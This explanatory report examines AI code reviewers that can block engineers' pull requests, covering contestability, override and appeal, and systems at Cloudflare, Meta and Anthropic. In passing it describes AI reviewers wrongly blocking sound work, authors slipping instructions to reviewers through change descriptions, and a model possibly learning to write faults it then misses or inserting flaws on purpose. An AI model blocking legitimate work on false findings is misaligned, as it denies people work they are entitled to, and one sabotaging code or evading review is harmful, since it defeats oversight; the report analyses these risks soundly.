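# Explanation, Override and Appeal When an AI System Can Block Colleagues' Work

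## What it means for an AI system to block a colleague's work

Some organisations let an AI system block a person's work until it passes the system's checks. The clearest examples come from software teams, where an AI reviewer reads each proposed change and can keep it out of the product. AI can now write code faster than people on these teams can review it, as Murphy-Hill notes in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

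Suppose an engineer at an online shop has fixed a fault in how the site looks up orders. At four in the afternoon she opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it is merged, or added to the shared code. The next deployment, which puts merged code into service for customers, is at five. The AI reviewer reports that text typed by a customer reaches a database query unchecked, which would let an attacker run commands on the database. It marks the finding as critical, which blocks her from merging. She thinks the finding is wrong because another service checks the text before it arrives, and the reviewer has read only the code in her own project.

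She has run into a gate, a check that work must pass before anyone can merge, deploy or accept it. A block occurs when the gate stops the work. The author, the person whose work is being checked, can ignore an ordinary review comment but not a block. The gate owner is the person or team that sets the gate's policy and answers for it.

Gates are older than AI reviewers. GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* describes, for example, administrators setting a minimum for coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run. An author can recompute coverage and get the same number, but an AI reviewer's finding is a judgement about what the code does, and it can be wrong even when everything has run as intended.

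Some companies already use AI systems that can block engineers' code. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change. A coordinating model weighs their findings and blocks the merge if any is critical, meaning that it will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) reports that every engineer's pull request at OpenAI goes through an automated security review that can block a merge with no person involved.

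Before building this system, Cloudflare tried existing review tools and found them too inflexible. It then gave a single model a rough prompt to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Such mistakes waste a minute of somebody's time when they are only comments, but they would have held up sound work if the model had been able to block it. In this report, a wrong block is a block on work that should have gone through.

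### Explanation, override and appeal

With the deployment an hour away, the easiest option for the engineer is to give in. She adds a redundant check, the reviewer passes the change, and nobody learns that the block was wrong. Contesting the block takes more effort, and "contesting" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

She can ask for an explanation of the block. The most useful explanation names the line of code, the rule it breaks and the harm that would follow. From that she can tell whether the reviewer missed the upstream check or knew of it and found a flaw in it. But the explanation alone changes nothing. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) argues that a challenge made without an explanation is arbitrary, and that without a means of challenge "explanations remain passive information".

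An override is an authorised person's decision to proceed despite the block. Her team lead might grant one because the reviewer is wrong, or because the reviewer is right but the shop is losing orders every minute and an hour's exposure would do less harm than waiting. Either way the change ships, and the override doesn't settle whether the block was correct.

An appeal is a request that someone other than the first decision-maker judge the blocked work again. In *Fair and Responsible AI*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) summarise research on procedural justice which found that people see a second review by the same decision-maker as less fair than a review by a new one. If the appeal takes longer than an hour, the engineer could win it and still miss her release.

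When a team offers only explanations, a colleague whose change is blocked knows why but still can't release it. Overrides let her release it, but a team that offers nothing else may collect hundreds of them without finding out how often the AI system is wrong.

### Where the idea of contestability comes from

Researchers use "contestability" to mean the practical ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), advising the US government on automated decisions about individuals, define it as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, so a complaints form that nobody reads would not qualify.

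Tad Hirsch and colleagues made an early use of the term in the design of AI systems in 2017, when they wrote about a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists. They worried that managers might use it to grade staff crudely, harming both therapists and patients. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) recounts that their remedy was to give users ways to disagree with the tool. Expert users would test early versions and correct them. They could also trace any prediction back to its basis, question the system's behaviour and record their disagreement. These users were professionals, and they could challenge a prediction before it led to a decision.

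Lawyers have approached the subject by looking at what happens after the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that an authority must give a person a fair hearing before or after it takes something from them. They sort existing schemes along two axes, one from fixed rules to looser standards and the other from mostly guaranteeing a procedure to establishing substantive rights. The second axis applies well to an office. A company that promises every blocked engineer an answer within the day guarantees a procedure, but it may never say what would get a block lifted. If it also commits to lifting any block whose finding the engineer shows to be false, it establishes a substantive right.

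A court case shows what the legal sense protects. The Houston school district evaluated its teachers with a statistical system, EVAAS, and ended some teachers' contracts based on its scores. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully that the district had violated their right to due process, because the company behind the system kept its method secret and the teachers had too little information to mount a meaningful challenge. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses the case to distinguish two design aims. In the paper's terms, designing for contestability lets expert users explore a system and give it feedback to improve its decisions, while designing for contestation gives people affected by a decision, who may never use the system themselves, the means to appeal.

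Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, try to combine both senses. They conclude from a systematic literature review that a contestable system stays open to human intervention throughout its life, including while its developers are still choosing data and rules. Their framework treats interactive control (which includes override), explanation, and requests for human review as distinct features. "Human controllers" correct or override the system's decisions, while "decision subjects" receive explanations and ask for review.

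The blocked engineer doesn't fit neatly into either role. She is a decision subject here because the decision is about her work, but on the next pull request she may be a controller, the reviewing colleague with the authority to let someone else's change through. Contestability in the design sense may settle her case in five minutes, if she can reply to the finding, point to the upstream check and have the AI reviewer look again with that information. Cloudflare's system leaves room for something like this, since it includes the comments on a change and the findings of earlier reviews in the coordinating model's instructions. If the second review also goes against her, she needs contestability in the legal sense, which means access to a person with the power to decide otherwise.

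Alfrink and colleagues report a stronger claim from the legal scholar Sarra, who argued in 2020 that no automated process can properly answer a challenge, because computation can show how a decision was made but never why it is a good one. The claim now holds only in part, since current AI reviewers write fluent justifications of their findings, and some of these are sound. But a reviewer still cannot take responsibility for the policy it applies. If the engineer objects that the gate should not treat this class of fault as critical, only the gate owner can act on the objection.

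### How a colleague differs from a citizen or a customer

Most writing on contestability focuses on outsiders, such as loan applicants, benefits claimants or users whose posts a platform has removed, and several of its assumptions do not hold inside a team.

An outsider typically faces the system's decision only once or rarely. Lyons and colleagues (2019) cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 245 chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. An engineer may encounter the gate several times a day and can probably message the person who owns it. She learns where it tends to be wrong, and she also learns what gets past it, which a loan applicant has little chance to do.

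The engineer whose work is blocked often knows things about it that the gate has no access to: what the neighbouring service does, why the odd-looking line is there, which customers depend on it. *Shaping Our Tools* bases its case for professionals such as doctors and lawyers on this kind of knowledge. It objects to making professionals passively receive a system's output and go outside the system to dispute it. It argues that their expertise should help govern the tool, including how it reasons and where it sets its thresholds. Applied to a gate, this means that the engineer can press the owner to change the policy for everyone, as well as free her own pull request. Cloudflare's security reviewer, for example, works under written instructions to leave out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and a colleague can read a policy in that form, argue with it and get it amended.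 Landau and colleagues see a similar benefit in government, where individual challenges can bring systemic errors to light.

Colleagues also share the gate's purpose. The engineer and the security team both want to keep attackers out of the shop's database, whereas a lender and a rejected applicant want different outcomes. Other things equal, a colleague's objection is therefore better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's.

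At ten to five, the engineer has a deadline and perhaps a manager waiting, and she wants her work to go through. If the flaw is real, much of the damage will fall on customers and whoever is on call that night. Even if she argues in good faith, these incentives still influence her, and she will probably believe her own argument. An author could also try to steer the AI reviewer through the same text she uses to reason with it. Cloudflare strips certain formatting marks from authors' descriptions of their changes because authors could use them to slip instructions to the reviewer, and the company describes its engineers as quite creative in testing new internal tools.

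The colleague's position is comfortable only up to a point. The Houston teachers were employees too, and that did not help them until they went to court. Their situation differed from the engineer's because EVAAS evaluated the teachers themselves, while a gate evaluates a piece of work. If a company starts counting blocks in performance reviews, the gate is evaluating people as well, which puts its colleagues in the teachers' position, and legal duties may follow.

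### The dilemma

Suppose the shop's gate blocks 100 changes in one month, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. (These figures are invented.) If no one can override or appeal a block, all 20 wrong ones stand. Sound fixes miss their release or are altered needlessly, and the AI system's decision is final even though the colleague it blocked knew better.

If any author can lift a block by typing a phrase, and under deadline nine in ten do so whether or not the block is right, 18 sound changes go through, along with 72 faulty ones. Ten blocks remain, eight right and two wrong, so the remaining blocks are no more accurate than before. This is hollowing out, in which people lift right blocks about as readily as wrong ones, and the check still appears on every pull request but stops very little.

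Under a third arrangement, the author has to show what makes the finding false. Suppose this lifts 16 of the 20 wrong blocks and only 4 of the 80 right ones. The gate then still stops 76 faulty changes and holds up 4 sound ones. The gap between the rates at which wrong and right blocks are lifted is therefore what matters, and a count of lifted blocks does not measure it. Authors' knowledge of the work widens the gap, and deadlines narrow it.

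Some attempts to measure contestability miss this. Moreira and colleagues propose a formal score for a system $A$:

$$\text{Contest}(A) = \alpha\,\text{XLC} + \beta\,\text{SLC} + \gamma \min_{s} \text{SR}(A,s)$$

XLC measures whether explanations give people something they can act on, and SLC measures whether a challenge can succeed, by correcting the decision or by changing the system. SR is the rate at which stakeholder $s$'s challenges succeed, so the last term rewards a system according to the success rate of its least successful challengers. The Greek letters are weights. Rewarding this makes sense when a claimant faces an indifferent agency. But a gate that yields to every challenge would get the maximum score on the last term, because that term doesn't account for whether the challenger was right.

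Cloudflare favours letting work through. A single warning on an otherwise clean change does not block it, and if a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the AI has found and logs the event. Alfrink and colleagues relay a caution that a person who intervenes may be biased and make a worse decision than the automated system would have, so they recommend comparing the results of human interventions with those of automated decisions.

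That caution matters more as the reviewers get better. OpenAI rates its own code-review models as superhuman on correctness and security, according to Four Signals. If that holds in daily use, an engineer who disagrees with the gate will be wrong more often than she expects. She may still be right today, because a reviewer can be better than any human at reading code and still have no information about the service that checks the text. Even with that service in place, the block may have been correct, because a nightly import job might also call her function and skip the check. Having to show where the check happens might have led her to that job before five o'clock, whereas typing a phrase would not have.

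## How the block is enforced, and how much power the AI is given

### From a finding to a disabled merge button

The AI reviewer that stopped the shop's engineer only reads code and reports a result. The block on merging comes from a rule that a person set in the repository, where the team keeps its shared code.

When the engineer opens her pull request on GitHub, a hosting service that many software teams use, GitHub notifies the reviewing service. The service fetches the change, runs the model over it and returns a status check, a short record that marks this exact version of the code as passed, failed or pending. An administrator has already made this a required status check in the rules for the main branch, the copy of the code from which the shop deploys, so GitHub disables the merge button until the check passes. If the engineer pushes a corrected version, the reviewer has to run again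 because the earlier result applies only to the earlier version.

If the service instead posts the same finding, word for word, as a comment beside the line of code, the engineer can disagree with the word "critical" and merge anyway, because GitHub's merge rules depend on checks and approvals, not on the wording of comments. Some teams also require every comment thread to be marked as resolved before merging, but the author can often do that herself with a click.

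Anthropic's manual *Claude Approvals* describes a check that counts how many people have approved a change and reports who still has to. A pull request may carry the title "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)", but the check blocks the merge only if the team has made it required in GitHub. Otherwise, the author can merge without passing the check.

A pull request can also show a pass without the AI having approved it. Claude Approvals has an observe mode, in which it posts what it would have decided but enforces nothing. *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* ("Claude Approvals' observe mode does not mean zero side effects"; ryanvale, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese forum, explains that the check then usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as passing. The article adds that once a team has a policy file, Anthropic's automatic code review usually stops for any pull request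 whose files all fall under the policy, unless the matching rule names the review explicitly. A team that adds Claude Approvals as an extra check can therefore lose the code review it already had, while every pull request still shows a pass.

The opposite failure is a required check that never reports a result. GitHub keeps the merge button disabled until it does, so an outage at the AI provider can hold up every pull request in the company. A blocked author then has no finding to dispute.

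The AI's power therefore depends on settings, and more people may control them than the gate owner expects. According to Anthropic, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn Claude Approvals on, provided the organisation has met the prerequisites, while an owner of the organisation can turn it off for everyone. In practice, teams give the AI one of three kinds of power, which differ mainly in who bears the consequences when the AI is wrong.

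| The AI may | Its objection | If it objects wrongly | If it misses a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | informs the author | she loses the time it takes to read it | a human reviewer may still catch it |
| Approve | sends the change to a person | the change waits in that person's queue | the change can ship with no second person having read it |
| Block | stops the change | the author must alter sound work or contest the finding | the outcome depends on who else reviews |

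A team can combine them, and some do.

### Advice only

GitHub argues for giving the AI the least power because developers own the merge button. An AI reviewer can point out faults, but a person decides what ships and answers for it afterwards. This argument is about responsibility, so making the reviewer more accurate doesn't refute it. The practical weakness is that somebody has to read the comments. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

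*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) is the most detailed published account of an AI reviewer that gives advice. It describes how OpenAI trained a version of Codex, its coding model, to review code and ran it on every pull request at the company. Most earlier attempts had shown the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, which is fast but hides how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When the researchers gave a model the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The wider access would have helped the shop's engineer only if the service that checks her text were in the same repository as her code.

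The team also decided which kind of error to tolerate. A reviewer's precision is the share of its findings that are right (for a gate, the share of its blocks), and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision, on the ground that people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, however sound it is technically. Their formula weighs what a finding can be expected to save against what it can be expected to cost. Write $p$ for the probability that the finding is correct, $C_{\text{saved}}$ for the harm avoided if it is, $C_{\text{check}}$ for the cost of somebody checking it, and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ for the damage from a wrong one, including lost trust. A finding is then worth raising when

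$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{check}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

A reviewer can therefore mention a serious fault on slight evidence, because a comment is little trouble and the fault, if real, would do a lot of harm. Even when the reviewer is certain of a fault, it may not be worth a comment if fixing it would prevent no harm. The researchers give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

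Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The researchers track the gap between those last two rates because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to write faults that it then misses in review. They take the similar rates as a sign that this has not happened, but acknowledge that there is no clean direct measurement and that the two kinds of pull request differ.

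The 52.7% figure is not the reviewer's precision, so it does not show that a gate built on the reviewer would be wrong nearly half the time. An author may agree with a finding and still leave the code alone because the fault is minor, because she plans to fix it in a later change, or because she has abandoned the pull request. She may also be wrong to reject a finding. In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalls hiring very experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments. They still found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they had not written the code and did not maintain the system. Since even experts paid to judge the comments struggled, an author's quick dismissal does not prove that a comment was wrong.

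A comment can also lead to a change without being right. The shop's engineer can add a redundant check just to get rid of the finding, and that would count as a success. Complying also takes little effort now, since authors at OpenAI often have Codex make the change for them. Still, the 52.7% figure shows that authors find about half the comments worth acting on when nobody forces them to. Once the same reviewer can block, nearly every finding will lead to a change or a dispute, and the rate of changes will no longer show how many comments authors find worth acting on. A team that plans to turn comments into blocks should collect this evidence first.

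### Approval only

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an AI system that approves some code changes with no human review and sends all others to a person. It can therefore pass work but cannot make the final decision to refuse it. The reason given is that Meta lacked the capacity to review every change promptly. Over a year, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

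When an engineer at Meta submits a change, called a diff, RADAR applies a series of filters, and the diff has to pass every one.

RADAR first checks whether a diff is eligible. The author must hold a suitable role or have committed more than ten diffs in the past year. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible for the code when it breaks, and software engineering interns must have been in the job for at least 60 days. RADAR excludes diffs that touch open-source code, fall under US financial-reporting law, or need additional reviews. It also excludes any diff that a reviewer has already rejected, so an author can't use RADAR to get around the rejection. Further rules exclude diffs that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

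RADAR then checks the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning prediction of how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a failure in the live service (a "production incident"). For human-written code, the default threshold admits only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own threshold.

Finally, a language model reads the code. It checks whether each change falls into a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and looks for risk signals, such as a logic error or a security vulnerability. It accepts the diff automatically only if every change is in a safe category, it finds no risk signals, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

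If the diff passes, the author can ship it immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards unless it also meets RADAR's stricter criteria for waiving that review. The author still decides whether to ship on RADAR's approval, wait for a human reviewer, or return the diff to the queue. If the diff fails at any stage, it goes to ordinary human review, as it would have before RADAR existed.

Machine-written code follows stricter rules in some respects. RACER, Meta's tool for automated code changes, works from prepared sets of instructions. To qualify, a set must have 60 days without production incidents, a low revert rate and few human rejections. Meta caps how many diffs a set may land each day and permanently excludes some sets that have caused incidents. Approved machine-written diffs land after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

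By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers undid RADAR-reviewed diffs after release at one third the rate of other diffs, and RADAR-reviewed diffs caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR takes only diffs that are unlikely to fail, so these ratios do not show that it reviews better than people do. It would have looked good even if its language model had approved every diff without reading it. Suppose that engineers revert 1% of the safer half of all diffs and 3% of the riskier half, whoever reviews them. A system that took only the safer half would show one third of the revert rate, even though its reviews made no difference. The risk score alone can produce gaps of this kind. Adams and colleagues illustrate its performance with a setting that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged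 diffs then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at less than half of it, a ratio of more than thirteen to one.

The paper calls the comparison "not a causal estimate" and notes that people can repair a fault without anyone recording an incident. The figures support the narrower conclusion that Meta found a large class of changes it could release without waiting for a human reviewer, at a failure rate well below that of its other changes. Meta could learn what human reviewers would have added by sending them a random sample of the approved diffs.

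Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and the ratios for reverts and incidents stayed favourable. Other parts of the system may have changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence about the threshold. Only 26.31% of diffs passed the verification step that RADAR uses for human-written code, so roughly three in four still went to a person.

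When RADAR refuses an author's work, she has to wait for a reviewer. This is an advantage over a block, because she doesn't have to prove anything to a machine and the reviewer can simply approve the work. But the advantage shrinks as the queue grows. If no reviewer were free at ten to five, the shop's engineer would miss her release under Meta's arrangement too.

#### Risk scores during a code freeze

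Meta first built the risk score for a different gate, the code freeze, which is a period when an organisation stops releasing changes, for instance because a failure would be unusually damaging or few engineers are available to fix one. Meta could use the score to release low-risk diffs during a freeze and hold back only the rest. It has since built about 20 features on the score, including one that assesses late additions to mobile releases.

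A gate of this type stops many harmless changes, because incidents are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 changes would cause an incident (an invented rate), the setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the bad ones would hold back 60 bad changes and 9,940 harmless ones. That can be sensible during a freeze, when the alternative is to hold back all 100,000, but it would be hard to defend on an ordinary day. Because the score doesn't identify a specific fault, someone whose change is held back has no finding to disprove and can only argue that the change deserves an exception.

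#### Claude Ship

Other companies can now buy a system with similar powers. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had launched a suite of agents that review, fix and approve pull requests under a team's policy. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* lists three components. Code Review looks for bugs and labels its findings as important, minor or already present before the change. PR Steward works through review comments and failing tests but leaves approving and merging to the team. Claude Approvals, the check described above, lets Claude approve routine changes where the policy allows it and leaves riskier ones to the people the team has named.

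The policy is a file of rules in the repository. Each rule matches certain files and sets how many people must approve a change to them, and if several rules match, the strictest applies. A team might require two people for billing code and one for test data once Code Review has passed. Rules can also depend on the size of the change or on a classifier, a model that assesses something about the change, such as how risky it is. When the check is in force and a change needs more approvals, people can give them without first refuting anything Claude found.

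The risk in this arrangement is letting too much through. Anthropic describes several ways a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The author may count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may require nobody else. If a rule requires no one, a bot's change can merge without anyone looking at it. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's may be enough. A rule that allows Claude to approve does not itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

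Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, objects to one use of this freedom. Mawer thinks the idea is sound but that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a team's AI agents unguarded. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the main branch, so an author cannot use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it. But a change to the agents' instructions affects all the work they do afterwards, so it is a poor candidate for light review. Mawer proposes a general rule that classifiers may add reviewers to a change but never remove them.

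That rule is attractive because a classifier error can, at worst, add an unnecessary reviewer. But it would forbid most of what RADAR does, and it would not reduce the backlog at a company whose reviewers already have thousands of changes waiting. When reviewers are so overloaded that they approve changes without reading them, their approval protects nobody. The rule suits sensitive files better than a whole repository.

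*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports 51 occasions on which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one developer's logs, and the developer may have sought a second opinion mainly on difficult changes, so the rate can't be generalized to ordinary work. It is still high enough that a team should check an AI reviewer's work with a different model before relying on its approval alone.

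### The power to block

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets its AI reviewers block merges. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's own code. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents then vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity. A separate security review follows, and Wang says open findings from either review block the merge.

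In the same process, Claude blocks changes it judges to be faulty, and an AI classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve each change. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

The agents vote before the system can block the author's work, so one agent's suspicion is not enough to stop her. This protects her only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If every agent lacks the same piece of information, such as what a neighbouring service does to a customer's text, they can agree unanimously on a wrong finding.

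From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team also releases changes gradually, puts new features behind switches so that it can turn them off quickly, and was presumably using better models by September than in June. Any of these could account for part of the fall. The revert rate can reflect faulty changes that the gate lets through, but not sound changes that it stops and that authors rewrite to satisfy it.

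A block causes another problem when the reviewer can find something new each time it runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. An AI author can work through that many rounds overnight, but a person with a release due that afternoon doesn't have time. If each round had a 10% chance of producing a new wrong finding, five rounds would produce at least one about 41% of the time. A gate owner can limit this by letting later rounds block only on the author's latest changes, or by leaving findings about older code as comments that don't block.

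The public evidence of a block is weaker for OpenAI. The claim that an AI security review there can stop a merge unaided comes from Four Signals, an aggregator, in a notice summarising an article from the technology site The New Stack. OpenAI's own account from December 2025 confirms that the AI reviews every pull request, but it describes comments and mentions no power to block. Trębacz and colleagues call the reviewer "a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment". OpenAI may well have added the block in the nine months between that account and the notice. Until a fuller account appears, Anthropic's and Cloudflare's descriptions of their own systems are better evidence of how a company runs such a block.

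A comment protects customers only if the author acts on it, and an author with reasons to hurry may not. This is the case for letting the AI block changes as well as advise on them, and it is stronger when the author is itself an AI system. Trębacz and colleagues warn that AI-written code may introduce severe vulnerabilities by accident or by intent, and argue that nobody can assume such systems are trustworthy. An agent that had introduced a flaw on purpose would be unlikely to remove it because of a comment. According to Four Signals, the OpenAI engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux says that automated review also frees people to discuss intent and design before anyone writes the code. That benefit depends on the blocks being right often enough that people do not spend the freed time contesting them.

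### How sure the AI should be before it blocks

OpenAI's formula covers comments, and a similar calculation gives a rule for blocks. Let $p$ again be the probability that the finding describes a real defect. $C_{\text{defect}}$ is the harm if the defect ships, and $C_{\text{delay}}$ is the harm from holding up a sound change. If the gate lets the change through, the expected loss is $p \times C_{\text{defect}}$. If it blocks, the expected loss is $(1-p) \times C_{\text{delay}}$, on the assumption that delay to a faulty change is no loss, because the author had to fix it anyway. Blocking is better when

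$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{delay}} < p\,C_{\text{defect}}$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{defect}}}$$

Suppose a wrong block makes the shop's engineer miss the five o'clock deployment, and the shop loses \$3,000 of orders overnight because her fix is not live. Suppose also that the reviewer has found a missing log entry, which would cost \$1,000 of somebody's time during a later investigation. (The amounts are invented.) The threshold is 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,000), or 75%, so the gate should block only if it is at least that sure.

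The reviewer needs far less confidence to comment on the same log entry than to block over it. If checking the comment costs \$20 and a false alarm does \$30 of damage, OpenAI's condition gives a threshold of (20 + 30) / (1,000 + 30), or about 5%. Between 5% and 75%, the reviewer should comment and leave the decision to the engineer, but a gate that blocks on every finding worth mentioning would block the work instead.

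The finding she actually received was that customers' text reaches the database unchecked. If a real flaw of this kind would cost \$57,000, the threshold for blocking falls to 3,000 / 60,000, or 5%, and the gate is right to stop her even if the finding is probably false. At that threshold, up to 19 out of 20 of the least certain blocks would be wrong, but each would still be worth making. A well-set gate for severe faults will therefore regularly stop people who have done nothing wrong, and it would look bad if judged by its precision alone.

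The calculation so far compares blocking with silence, but the gate owner could also have the reviewer leave a comment. If authors would act on a share $a$ of the correct comments anyway, a block prevents only the harm from the remaining $1-a$, and the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}} + (1-a)\,C_{\text{defect}}}$$

If $a$ is one half, the threshold rises from 5% to about 10% for the database flaw and from 75% to about 86% for the log entry. One half is a guess. OpenAI's 52.7% is the share of all comments that authors act on, and they probably act on correct ones more often, particularly if the fault is severe. The case for a block weakens as authors become more conscientious.

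The same test applies to the risk score from the code freeze. In the invented example, 60 of 10,000 held-back changes would have caused an incident, so $p$ averages 0.6%. Holding them back is worthwhile only if an incident does at least 166 times as much harm as delaying a harmless change. That may well be true during a freeze at a company of Meta's size.

Two of the inputs are hard to obtain. Someone has to check a model's stated confidence against outcomes before it can be treated as a probability. RADAR's 8 out of 10 would mean 80% only if four in five of the judgements with that score proved correct, and Adams and colleagues report no such test. $C_{\text{delay}}$ varies from one pull request to the next, and the AI reviewer usually has no way of knowing it. The same finding on the same code may justify a block on Monday morning but not just before a release that will stop the shop losing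 orders. The pull request's author knows $C_{\text{delay}}$ best, but she also has a motive to exaggerate it.

But the gate owner can reduce $C_{\text{delay}}$. The \$3,000 is based on a wrong block lasting until the next day's deployment. If the engineer could get it lifted in ten minutes, the block might cost \$100, and the threshold for the log entry would drop from 75% to about 9%. A team that can correct wrong blocks quickly can let its AI block on weaker evidence, as long as the quick route does not release faulty changes just as easily.

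## The reasons given with a block

How quickly a team can correct a wrong block depends a good deal on what the author learns when the system blocks her work. She needs to know how to fix the work if the block is right, and she needs a claim specific enough to disprove if it is wrong.

Many reasons help people fix the blocked work but not judge whether the block was correct. Suppose the message to the shop's engineer reads "Add input validation to this function and the check will pass." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the outcome. It is useful if the flaw is real. But if another service already checks the text, the message leads her to add a redundant check, and she never learns that the reviewer had no access to that service.

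Researchers call help of this kind recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, say that whether a rejected loan applicant seeks recourse or contests the decision depends on what she believes. An applicant who accepts that she would probably have defaulted wants to know what to change, such as paying off another loan first. One who believes she would have repaid wants evidence that the lender misjudged her. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims at a better future decision, while contesting aims to undo a past one. An engineer can push a new version within minutes, so either route can get her code merged. That makes complying with a wrong block more tempting for her than for a borrower.

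### What lenders must tell a rejected applicant

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, with the name, address and telephone number of the person or office to ask.

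Under Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a decision against an applicant by saying that it followed the lender's "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant's score was too low. Both reasons may be true, but neither gives the applicant anything to change or check. A gate that reports only "security policy violation" or "risk score above threshold" creates the same problem for the people whose work it blocks.

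The lender still has to identify the principal reasons. For systems that award points for each factor, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200.

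| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit limits | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Payment record | 40 | 60 | 20 | 85 | 45 |
| Time in job | 45 | 60 | 15 | 63 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| Total | 130 | 200 | 70 | 235 | 105 |

The first method ranks her use of credit limits as the main reason, and the second ranks her payment record first. The ranking depends on whom the lender compares her with, so there is no single correct ranking, even when the score is a simple sum that anyone can inspect. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted.

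The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). If the lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. Gates often combine stages too, such as fixed rules, a risk classifier and a model that reads the code. If the classifier stopped a change because of its size, an engineer who argues about her code is wasting her time.

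Lenders also have to distinguish a refusal from a request for information. If an application lacks something the applicant can supply, the lender may send a notice that lists what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline. If the lender already has enough information to decide and refuses, it can't give missing information as the reason. AI reviewers tend to confuse the two. The shop's reviewer had established only that it found no check in one project, but it made the much larger claim that customers' text reaches the database unchecked. A request to show where the check happens would have been accurate and could have held the merge just as firmly.

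#### Complex models, and what remains of the guidance

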